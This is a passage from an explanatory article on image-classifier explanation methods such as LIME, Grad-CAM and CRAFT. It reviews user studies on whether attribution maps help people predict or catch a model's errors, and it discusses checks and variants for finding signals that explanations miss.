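Here f(x) is the network's output for a new image x, ψ_K(x) is the prediction of a person who studied K examples with explanations, and ψ₀(x) is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without explanations. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The table combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 examples.

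| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues didn't test LIME. The most similar method they tested was Occlusion, which also hides parts of the image. Unlike LIME, Occlusion hides one patch at a time, doesn't follow the outlines of objects and doesn't fit a surrogate, so its results are only a rough guide to how LIME would have done.

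Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves. No method helped on foxes.

The utility scores understate how much the explanations helped on leaves. People without explanations already predicted 75 percent of the leaf outputs correctly, compared with 62 percent for huskies and wolves, so the highest possible utility was 1.33 for leaves and 1.62 for huskies and wolves. With Occlusion explanations, people made about 35 percent fewer errors on huskies and wolves and about 30 percent fewer on leaves, although the improvement on leaves was not statistically significant.

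The bottom row is for a map that marks whatever stands out to the eye. Colin and colleagues included it to check whether looking at any map makes people pay more attention. They conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on leaves this map did slightly better than no explanation, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

The plain gradient was one of the two weakest methods on huskies and wolves but among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that it suits fine details, such as veins, but breaks a large area of snow into scattered specks. Grad-CAM and Occlusion show large areas well but blur fine details, and LIME's segments would presumably do the same.

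### Three possible reasons for the failure on foxes

Colin and colleagues first checked whether the fox maps were less faithful to the network, using a test that hides the highest-scoring pixels. The fox maps did no worse than the others on this test, and some of the methods that scored as most faithful were among the least useful to people. Such tests can be misleading, as Zhang and colleagues found, so this result doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant.

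They also considered whether the maps were too complicated to read, measuring each map's complexity by the size of its compressed image file. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why they failed.

The researchers' favoured explanation is that the highlighted parts of the two foxes look too much alike. They cut out the regions that each method marked as most important and compared them between the two classes, using a measure meant to approximate how people judge similarity. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Over the 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation between similarity and utility is about −0.75.

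The correlation is strong, but it comes from only three tasks. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps may stop helping once the similarity passes a threshold. In their results, however, Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves despite a similarity of 0.41, which was as high as any method's on foxes.

The husky network followed one simple rule, which accounted for its mistakes as well as its correct answers, but the fox network may have confused the animals for a different reason in each photograph. If so, 15 examples could not have taught anyone a rule. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Thomas Fel, who worked on the study, considers whether the problem lies partly in the networks, which may need training to reason more like people before anyone can make sense of their explanations.

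### The right ear for an unknown reason

Similar-looking regions are a problem because a map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. Colin and colleagues give the example of a highlighted ear. The highlight would be the same if the network had responded to the ear's shape, which could have been pointed or round, or to its width at the base.

In a constructed example, LIME explains why a photograph of a fox in profile was classified as a kit fox. The one visible ear is large and pale, with fine fur, and forms its own segment. Three classifiers each use a different property of the ear.

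| Property that makes the classifier answer "kit fox" | Output for the photograph | Output with the ear blacked out | LIME's weight for the ear | Output for a new fox with a large, dark, woolly ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pale ear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine fur on the ear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LIME finds the right segment in all three cases, with a perfect fit. As with the mole in the LIMEcraft example, switching the segment off removes all its properties together, so the explanations are identical. A user who sees only this explanation can't know what the classifier will do with the new fox.

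Comparing several explanations can reveal more about which feature the model uses. If the highlighted ears in five photographs are all large but differ in colour, size is a better guess than colour. Participants may have learned to predict the leaf network this way, from maps that only showed where to look. The user has to notice what the highlighted parts share and how they differ from those of the other class, which is hard if the two classes look alike.

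The paper that introduced LIME contains an early example of the problem. The Inception network misclassified a picture of an acoustic guitar, giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues took this as the reason for the mistake. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so we can't tell from the explanation what made this one look electric.

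### Adding what the model sees

If people fail because they don't know what the network sees, telling them should help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tested this on the same three tasks. Their method looks for recurring visual patterns, which they call concepts, inside the network. It cuts many small pieces out of images that the network assigns to one class, records the network's internal response to each piece, and solves

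minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each row of A holds the network's response to one piece of an image. Each column of W is a concept, and U holds the strength of every concept in every piece. For each concept, the user sees the pieces in which it is strongest and an estimate of how much it matters to the prediction. CRAFT can also draw a separate map for each concept of where it occurs in a photograph.

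For example, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. CRAFT found two main concepts, which the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants", and they suggest that the network had learned to associate both with pictures of people using shovels. CRAFT doesn't name the concepts itself, so users still have to interpret the image pieces.

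| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM map | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT's concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT's concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, concepts alone were about as useful as the best ordinary map, and concepts with maps were clearly better than either. Participants who saw both predicted about 94 percent of the network's outputs. This supports the idea that where and what are separate pieces of information and that people benefit from having both. The comparison is imperfect because Fel and colleagues took the Grad-CAM and baseline scores from the earlier study instead of testing new groups alongside their own.

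On leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the best ordinary maps, and on foxes it failed, as every other method did. If the lack of "what" information had been the only obstacle, CRAFT should have helped with the foxes. Either its concepts didn't capture the difference between the foxes, or the network's behaviour was too irregular to learn from a few examples. The where/what distinction therefore explains some failures of attribution maps, but the fox task doesn't prove it.

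CRAFT also needs access to the network's internal layers, which LIME doesn't.

### Agreeing with the model without understanding it

The simulation tests measure whether people can predict a model, which is different from trusting it or agreeing with it. A doctor may trust a model without being able to predict its answers, and an engineer may distrust a model because they can predict it perfectly, just as most of the students distrusted the model once they knew about the snow. Explanations can affect prediction, trust and agreement separately.

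In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One experiment used everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other used 120 breeds of dog. The classifier was right about a third of the photographs and wrong about another third. The researchers had altered the rest almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. They compared Grad-CAM with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the classifier's answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgements.

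| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The map of the most eye-catching object came from a separate program that did not use the classifier, yet it was about as useful as Grad-CAM. Heatmaps may therefore have helped people in large part by showing them where the object was.

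With the dog images, Extremal Perturbation and the similar training images made people significantly worse at judging the labels. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, higher than any group, so participants evidently accepted too many wrong labels. On the altered dog photographs, all the explanations tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body without singling out any breed feature. Such a heatmap fits almost any breed, so it can seem to support a wrong label as well as a right one.

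The explanations were more helpful on unaltered photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the ImageNet results to match how often easy and hard photographs normally occur, people with heatmaps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone, compared with 4 points for people who saw only its confidence. But the heatmaps that helped included the one made without using the classifier.

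### Data scientists who explained away an error

Experts can also accept an explanation without questioning it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes. About half used SHAP, and the others used a model that adds up a separate curve for each column and displays the curves. None used LIME.

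The researchers had planted several common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values, which made the predicted income jump at 38. The tools showed this jump clearly, but only 4 of the 11 participants expressed doubt about it, even with any mention of confusion counted as doubt. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

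Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw displays manipulated to make the least important columns appear the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness highly, and fewer than 6 percent could accurately describe what the scores in the displays meant.

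The explanation contained the jump at age 38, but people found reasons to accept it. Better features would not have solved this problem. The study also didn't ask participants to predict the model's outputs, so its results are evidence about their trust and their ability to find errors, not about how well they could simulate the model.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from reasonably accurate models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of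 the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate. The normal models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps appeared to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95 percent interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the harm, but they didn't prevent all of it.

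The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers had trained to recognise age but presented as a pneumonia detector. It gave high scores to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap marked the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. These were obviously the wrong places to look for a lung disease, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

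The heatmap showed where the model had looked, but it didn't indicate that the model was estimating age. A clinician who saw the highlighted bones could have concluded that the model was unreliable or that the heatmap was slightly imprecise. The study measured diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show how many clinicians drew either conclusion. It does show that marking the right place was not enough to protect patients from a biased model.

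Newer work suggests the problem is wider. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods were often associated with better opinions of the AI, but their effects on decisions and overreliance were less clear. Explanations based on examples or concepts improved opinions and objective results in several studies. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile, so the methods' ranking could still change.

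Studies that ask people what they think of LIME can't fill this gap. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), for example, asked participants to rate LIME and Grad-CAM for usefulness, clarity and effect on confidence. Of 26 participants, 20 gave Grad-CAM at least 3 out of 5 for usefulness, and one benefit they mentioned was that it confirmed medical suspicions. A heatmap can confirm a suspicion by marking the area the doctor was already worried about, even if the model is using a different feature of that area.

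### Knowing what to look for and testing a guess

A reasonable reply to these results is that an explanation may only help people who already have some idea of what could be wrong and a way to test what the explanation suggests. The students in the wolf study had both to some extent. They had studied machine learning, and two of the ten photographs worked as a test because the background pointed to one animal and the picture showed the other.

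Kaur and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. One data scientist said it was hard to evaluate the tool's output "without a hypothesis" and wanted to ask it follow-up questions. But experience did not always help. The jump in age worried a participant with two months of experience, while another with four years saw no warning signs in a manipulated display.

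Explanations don't always help people, even when they know what to look for or can test their guesses. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a warning about planted cues didn't change the median ratings of people who saw SmoothGrad maps. Arora and colleagues' participants saw the classifier's response to every edit, but LIME's highlights still didn't help them.

A test can expose a wrong guess. Replacing the sky in the sepia photograph would show a user that the sky isn't responsible for the score, though not that the tint is. Developers can run such tests because they can send the model as many altered images as they like. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a single X-ray of each patient and couldn't check what the model would have predicted for the same lungs in a younger body.

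## Checking for a missing signal and changing the features

Developers can usually query their own models as often as they like, so they can look for a missing signal before anyone relies on an explanation. The easiest checks use outputs that LIME has already collected. Editing the input takes more work, but it is the only way to test a property that LIME never changes.

### Reading the masked samples

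The R² is easier to interpret alongside the spread of the model's outputs over the masked samples, such as their standard deviation. Sokol and colleagues point out that a surrogate can't be meaningful if the model gives nearly the same output for every sampled row of a table. The same is true for masked versions of a photograph or text.

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph at 0.91 and every masked sample between 0.84 and 0.92. The surrogate's R² could still be 0.95, because R² measures the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate reproduces, however small that variation is. The surrogate's weights will be tiny, leaving most of the 0.91 unexplained. Either no feature represents the signal, the fill value doesn't remove it, or the classifier gives almost any image a high score. A single query with a plain grey image tests the last possibility.

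A wide spread with a low R² suggests that features interact or, in a table, that a threshold falls inside a range. A wide spread with a high R² does not rule out a missing signal, since the sepia photograph with grey fill produced this result even though the tint was missing.

Querying the classifier on the sample with every feature off also helps, since LIME's random patterns almost never include it. If the photograph still scores high when only mean-coloured patches are left, masking has left most of the evidence in the image. The test doesn't show whether the classifier is using the colours of the patches or the outlines between them.

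A few more queries can test whether the weights add up. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) did this with the Eskimo dog photograph. LIME gave the two most important segments weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the top segment visible, the classifier's probability was 77 percent. According to the weights, revealing the second as well should have added about 30 percentage points, but it added four.

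### Repeating the explanation with other segments and fills

If an explanation changes when the segments or the fill value change, the user knows not to trust a single version. When Sokol and Flach replaced mean-colour fill with black, the same two segments stayed on top but swapped places, as one weight fell from 0.409 to 0.299 and the other rose from 0.326 to 0.332. A fairly stable ranking like this can hide a large effect of the fill, since the same switch had removed most of the classifier's confidence when only one segment was visible.

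Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) compared these choices more systematically in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. To explain a network that marks floods in satellite radar images, they hid one region at a time and fitted no surrogate, a simpler method than LIME. The regions were squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, or superpixels of similar size. Schlegel and Hänsch filled the hidden regions in five ways: with the lowest value in the image channel, the average value of a class, a random constant based on the surroundings, a patch from another image, or the region's own pixels in random order.

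Different choices could produce contradictory maps for the same prediction. Large regions got higher scores than small ones because hiding more of an image usually changes the output more. A large square over a narrow river also covered the banks, so its score couldn't show whether the river or the banks mattered.

The fills also caused problems. Water looks dark in radar images, so the lowest value in a channel is evidence of a flood rather than a neutral fill. In a separate test, Schlegel and Hänsch tried to delete regions by adding random noise, and the network classified the noise as water. Anyone who repeats an explanation should therefore choose fills that are unlikely to fail in the same way, which requires some knowledge of the data.

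Shuffling a region's pixels is especially useful for checking whether a model uses colour, because it keeps the colours but destroys their arrangement. With the sepia photograph, shuffling would leave every pixel sepia and give all the segments zero weight, whereas filling them with grey gives them weights proportional to their areas. This difference suggests that colour matters more than what the segments show. It isn't conclusive, because a real network might also react to the speckled look of a shuffled patch.

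Agreement between explanations is weaker evidence than disagreement. Schlegel and Hänsch note that explanations can agree and still all be wrong. On the sepia photograph, LIME with grey fill would produce a perfect fit with any set of segments, and every explanation would omit the tint.

### Changing a suspected property directly

In this constructed example, a classifier gives a photograph of a street a "retro" score of 0.91. LIME divides the photograph into 12 segments and hides them with mean-colour fill. Hiding any single segment moves the score by at most 0.05. The photograph has a brown tint, so the developer restores natural colours without changing the objects or the brightness. The score drops to 0.12.

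All 12 segments are still present in the recoloured photograph, so the surrogate's output is still about 0.91, which is wrong by 0.79. Even if recolouring counted as switching every segment off, since it alters them all, 12 effects of at most 0.05 would change the output by no more than 0.60, which is too little to account for the error.

Interactions between the segments could still explain the rest, and the change might have affected something besides the tint, so the developer tries several more inputs.

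| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.91 |
| The most influential segment hidden | 0.86 |
| All 12 segments hidden with their mean colours | 0.84 |
| Natural colours restored | 0.12 |
| Blue tint instead of brown | 0.17 |
| Brown tint kept, whole photograph slightly darker | 0.90 |
| A different photograph in natural colours | 0.08 |
| The same different photograph with a brown tint | 0.88 |

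With all segments hidden, the score is 0.84, so brown patches are almost enough by themselves, and the contents of the segments can't explain the large drop. The blue version shows that the color of the tint matters, and the darker version shows that the classifier doesn't react strongly to every edit. In the last two rows, the brown tint also has a large effect on a photograph of something else.

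This is much stronger evidence about the tint than any LIME explanation could give, but the developer had to suspect the tint first. If the classifier had relied on faint film grain instead, restoring the colours might have changed nothing, and the developer might have wrongly concluded that the photograph contained no missing signal. Trying more edits helps only if one of them alters the signal. Larson and Leach could test the tobacco codes by painting over them because they already knew about them.

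The test can also miss a signal that the classifier uses if the image contains other evidence for the same class. For example, if the street contains a vintage car that is enough for a high score by itself, the score will stay high after the tint is removed, even though the classifier uses the tint in other photographs. Edits can also cause false alarms, because software that changes colours may also change the contrast or leave artefacts, and either could affect the score. Both problems are reasons to repeat the edit on many images, including some from other classes.

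If a check does find a problem, the right change depends on its cause.

| Cause | Check that can reveal it | Change that can help |
|---|---|---|
| No feature expresses the signal, as with the tint | Direct edit | A feature for the property itself |
| Features interact, as in "not bad" | Low R² | Interaction terms or a tree |
| A coarse segment mixes opposite effects, as with the number plate and headlights | Finer segments | Segments that separate the parts |
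| The fill value leaves the signal in place | Small spread of outputs, or a different fill | A fill that removes the signal |

For the street photograph, the developer could add the tint as a thirteenth feature, which LIME would switch off by restoring the natural colours. If the tint has roughly the same effect whichever segments are visible, it will get a weight of about 0.79. The explanation would then include the tint, but the developer would know to add it only because they had already found it by editing the photograph directly.

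### Segments that follow objects

Most work on better image features has tried to make the segments match objects. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's colour-based segmentation with SAM, the object-outlining network that had also suited the hand-built colour counter. Their method, DSEG-LIME, arranges SAM's outlines in a hierarchy, starting with whole objects, and can then split the most important ones into parts. It drops outlines of fewer than 500 pixels and assigns uncovered areas to the nearest segment.

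They explained the predictions of an EfficientNet image classifier for 100 images and adjusted the other segmentation algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM. Each explanation had up to three segments. The table shows the results with ordinary LIME. The last column gives average ratings from 87 people, who ranked the five explanations of each of 20 images from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Segmentation | Prediction changed when the explanation was hidden | Prediction stayed the same when only the explanation was visible | Average rating |
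|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |

SAM has a large advantage in the first column, more likely because colour-based algorithms split an object into several pieces than because SAM's explanations were larger. When an object is split, an explanation limited to three segments leaves some of it visible, and the classifier can still recognise it. SAM's explanations did cover somewhat more of the image, which makes it easier to change a prediction, but SLIC's were nearly as large and changed only 39.

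The other results favor SAM less clearly. SAM had almost no advantage when only the explanation was visible. In a test that removed segments one by one, SAM did worse than SLIC and Watershed with ordinary LIME but did best with three LIME variants. For a ResNet tested on 50 images, hiding the explanation changed 27 predictions with SAM and 18 to 20 with the other algorithms.

The ratings show that people prefer explanations that outline whole objects, but they don't show that such explanations help people predict what the classifier will do. Raters were asked which image best explained the predicted concept, and a neatly outlined gorilla is an appealing answer whatever the classifier uses.

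Object segments mainly help with badly placed boundaries. They can also hide some interactions by putting the interacting parts into one segment. They don't help with a tint, and they may make the fill problem worse, because hiding a gorilla with mean-colour fill would leave a gorilla-shaped patch that a classifier might still recognise.

SAM also has to detect the object. In a photograph of a hermit crab that hardly stood out from the sand, it treated the whole image as a single segment, so LIME could only compare the intact image with a fully masked one. SLIC at least divided the image into parts.

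### How much the segmentation matters

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*, tested more than 300 combinations of segments, sampling and scoring formulas on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. This took nearly a billion queries. They hid the pixels of each photograph in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and recorded the average output for the original class. Their quality measure is the difference:

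quality = average output (least important first) − average output (most important first)

The two averages correspond to the insertion and deletion scores that Telnoff and colleagues used, so a good explanation scores high. The table gives the average quality in percentage points for four scoring formulas. PDA scores a segment by the average drop in output when it is hidden, and RISE by the average output when it is visible. "Per pixel" means that scores blend near segment edges.

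| Segments and scores | LIME | Kernel SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, per segment | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Grid, per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, per segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

For LIME, changing from a grid to SLIC raised the quality by 2.4 points, and also blending the scores added 0.8. The differences between formulas within a row are only 0.9 to 1.3 points. A developer with limited time should therefore work on the segments before replacing LIME with a related method.

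The number of samples mattered even more than the segmentation. With random sampling, LIME's average quality was 6.8 with 50 samples, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000. The formula also mattered when samples were scarce. PDA and RISE reached 16.0 with the same 50 random samples. LIME's regression had to estimate up to 49 weights and a constant from those samples, which left almost no extra data to average out the noise.

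A high quality score doesn't rule out a missing signal, because the measure itself relies on masking, replacing hidden pixels with the photograph's average colour. A sepia photograph would stay sepia however much of it was hidden, so for a classifier that uses only the tint, every explanation would get a quality of zero. Pihlgren and Främling also say that nobody knows whether their measure predicts how useful an explanation is to people.

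### Trees instead of straight lines

Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree keeps the segments but replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree, which can express interactions. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball "tennis ball", and LIME gave the segment with the ball by far the largest weight. The tree showed that this prediction also required at least one of two neighbouring segments to be visible. When both were hidden and the ball was still visible, the prediction changed to "golden retriever" with a probability of 91 percent. A sum of separate weights can't express a rule that requires the ball and at least one of its neighbours.

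On 100 ImageNet photographs, the linear surrogate's mean squared error for the top class was 0.034, or a typical error of about 0.19 in the probability. A shallow tree reduced it to 0.007, or a typical error of about 0.08. A tree with a branch for every masking pattern reproduced the classifier's outputs on the masked samples exactly. Covering every pattern takes 1,024 queries for 10 segments, but about two million for 21, the average number in Knab and colleagues' experiment with SAM.

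A tree solves the problem of interactions and leaves the other three causes, including the missing tint, as they were.

Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Participants saw explanations of images containing three objects and answered six questions with each method, such as how the presence of the cat affected the classifier's confidence in the dog. They answered 25 percent more questions correctly with the trees than with LIME, but all eight found LIME easy or very easy to use and the trees difficult or very difficult.

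The researchers conclude that participants were overconfident about LIME. That fits the larger studies in which people's ratings didn't match their performance, but eight people are too few to estimate how common or large the effect is. All the questions were about objects that had their own segments, so the pilot tested how well people could read the explanations, not whether a signal was missing from them.

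### What the LIME variants change

The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants of LIME and marks which step each one changes. By its table, 18 change how LIME creates the features, 19 change the sampling but not the features, and 11 change only the surrogate or the presentation. Those 11 can correct a poor fit but can't recover a signal that never varies in the masked samples.

The survey sorts the problems that variants address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. It has no separate category for missing signals, even though a variant can score well on stability or fidelity while its explanations all omit the same signal.

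Some variants create features that default LIME lacks. For audio, SoundLIME can divide a recording by frequency as well as by time, as the example with two tones needed. Another, audioLIME, separates a song into sources such as vocals, piano and drums. Several others change what replaces a hidden feature. SLICE uses an adaptive blur for images, and SS-LIME uses words with similar meanings for text. A blur would remove fine texture but leave a tint, so these replacements also need to suit the suspected signal.

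It is hard to tell which variants work best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the methods, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, suggest testing each building block of an explanation method separately before testing the whole. For LIME, this would mean checking whether the features can express a known signal before asking users what they think of the finished explanation.

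### Concepts and features inside the model

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that any method for scoring features can also score named concepts, such as "striped" or "sepia", by treating them as the features. The explanation can then include a signal that belongs to the whole image. It also tells the user what the model responds to, which a highlighted segment can't do.

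Someone still has to choose the concepts and find a way to switch each one off without changing the others. Restoring the colours of a photograph is fairly easy, but making a street look less old-fashioned would change many things at once. Like a list of edits, a list of concepts will also miss any signal that nobody thought of.

Sparse autoencoders may help find a missing signal without someone having to guess it first. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Since the features come from the model, they might include a signal that no person would have suggested. People must then work out what each feature means, usually by looking at texts that activate it strongly.

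In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores for such features match their real effects. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a small classifier to judge film reviews from these features and used SHAP to explain it.

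In one part of the test, they changed sentences in a known way, either deleting the only word that expressed an opinion or adding an opinion to a neutral sentence. They then measured how well SHAP's scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. They used the AUROC, which is another name for the AUC in the hip X-ray study, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Edit | Language model's output moved in the expected direction | AUROC of SHAP's scores |
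|---|---|---|
| Opinion word removed | 77% | 0.520 |
| Opinion added | 70% | 0.792 |

SHAP found the added opinions fairly well, but its scores for removed words were close to guessing. Most of the removals had affected the language model, so a lack of effect does not fully explain the poor scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a removal changes many features by small amounts, none of them large enough to stand out. Another possible reason is that the scores apparently describe the edited sentence, which no longer contains the removed cue. LIME has similar trouble when the absence of something decides a prediction.

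The researchers also compared three attribution methods with the measured effects of changing individual features. The methods' rankings of the features matched each other more closely (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than they matched the size of the measured effects (at most 0.28). Part of this gap may arise because the methods explained the small classifier, while the researchers measured effects on the language model itself.

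The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, so larger models may give different results. It does show that an attribution method can score features badly even when they are found inside the model. This approach requires access to the model's internal activity, so it can't replace LIME for someone who can only send inputs and read outputs.

### Models that need no separate explanation

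Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people shouldn't rely on methods like LIME for important decisions. An explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems. She also disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, and her objection is strongest for tables whose columns have clear meanings.

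The tint example strengthens her argument, because LIMEtree's complete tree matches the classifier perfectly on every masked sample and still gives the wrong idea of what would happen if the colours changed. With a readable model, a signal can't be missing from the explanation, because the explanation is the model. Sokol and Vogt therefore call the outputs of such models inherently truthful and say that researchers only need to test whether people understand them in a particular setting.

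That test can still fail. Sokol and Vogt cite studies in which people found linear models confusing, and others in which drawings of decision trees led people to assume the feature at the top was the most important. Arora and colleagues found that even showing people the exact weights of a logistic regression hardly helped them guess its predictions.

People can interpret a simple formula only if they also understand its inputs. The wolf classifier was a logistic regression, but its inputs came from inside a neural network, so reading its coefficients could not have revealed that it relied on snow. Raw photographs and recordings first have to be turned into meaningful quantities, and a neural network usually does this.

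Separate explanations are also worth keeping for practical reasons. Pihlgren and Främling note that readable models do not help with the vast number of unreadable models that people already use and continue to develop. Knab and colleagues write in their survey that readable models may also lack the predictive power of neural networks.

Developers can measure how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model. A lender with a table of loan applications can train a short scoring system and a neural network, then compare them on the same applicants. If the scoring system is about as accurate, Rudin's argument is hard to rebut, since LIME would add uncertainty without any benefit. An outside auditor of a hospital's X-ray model can't replace the model, but can use LIME to decide which parts of the image to edit first.
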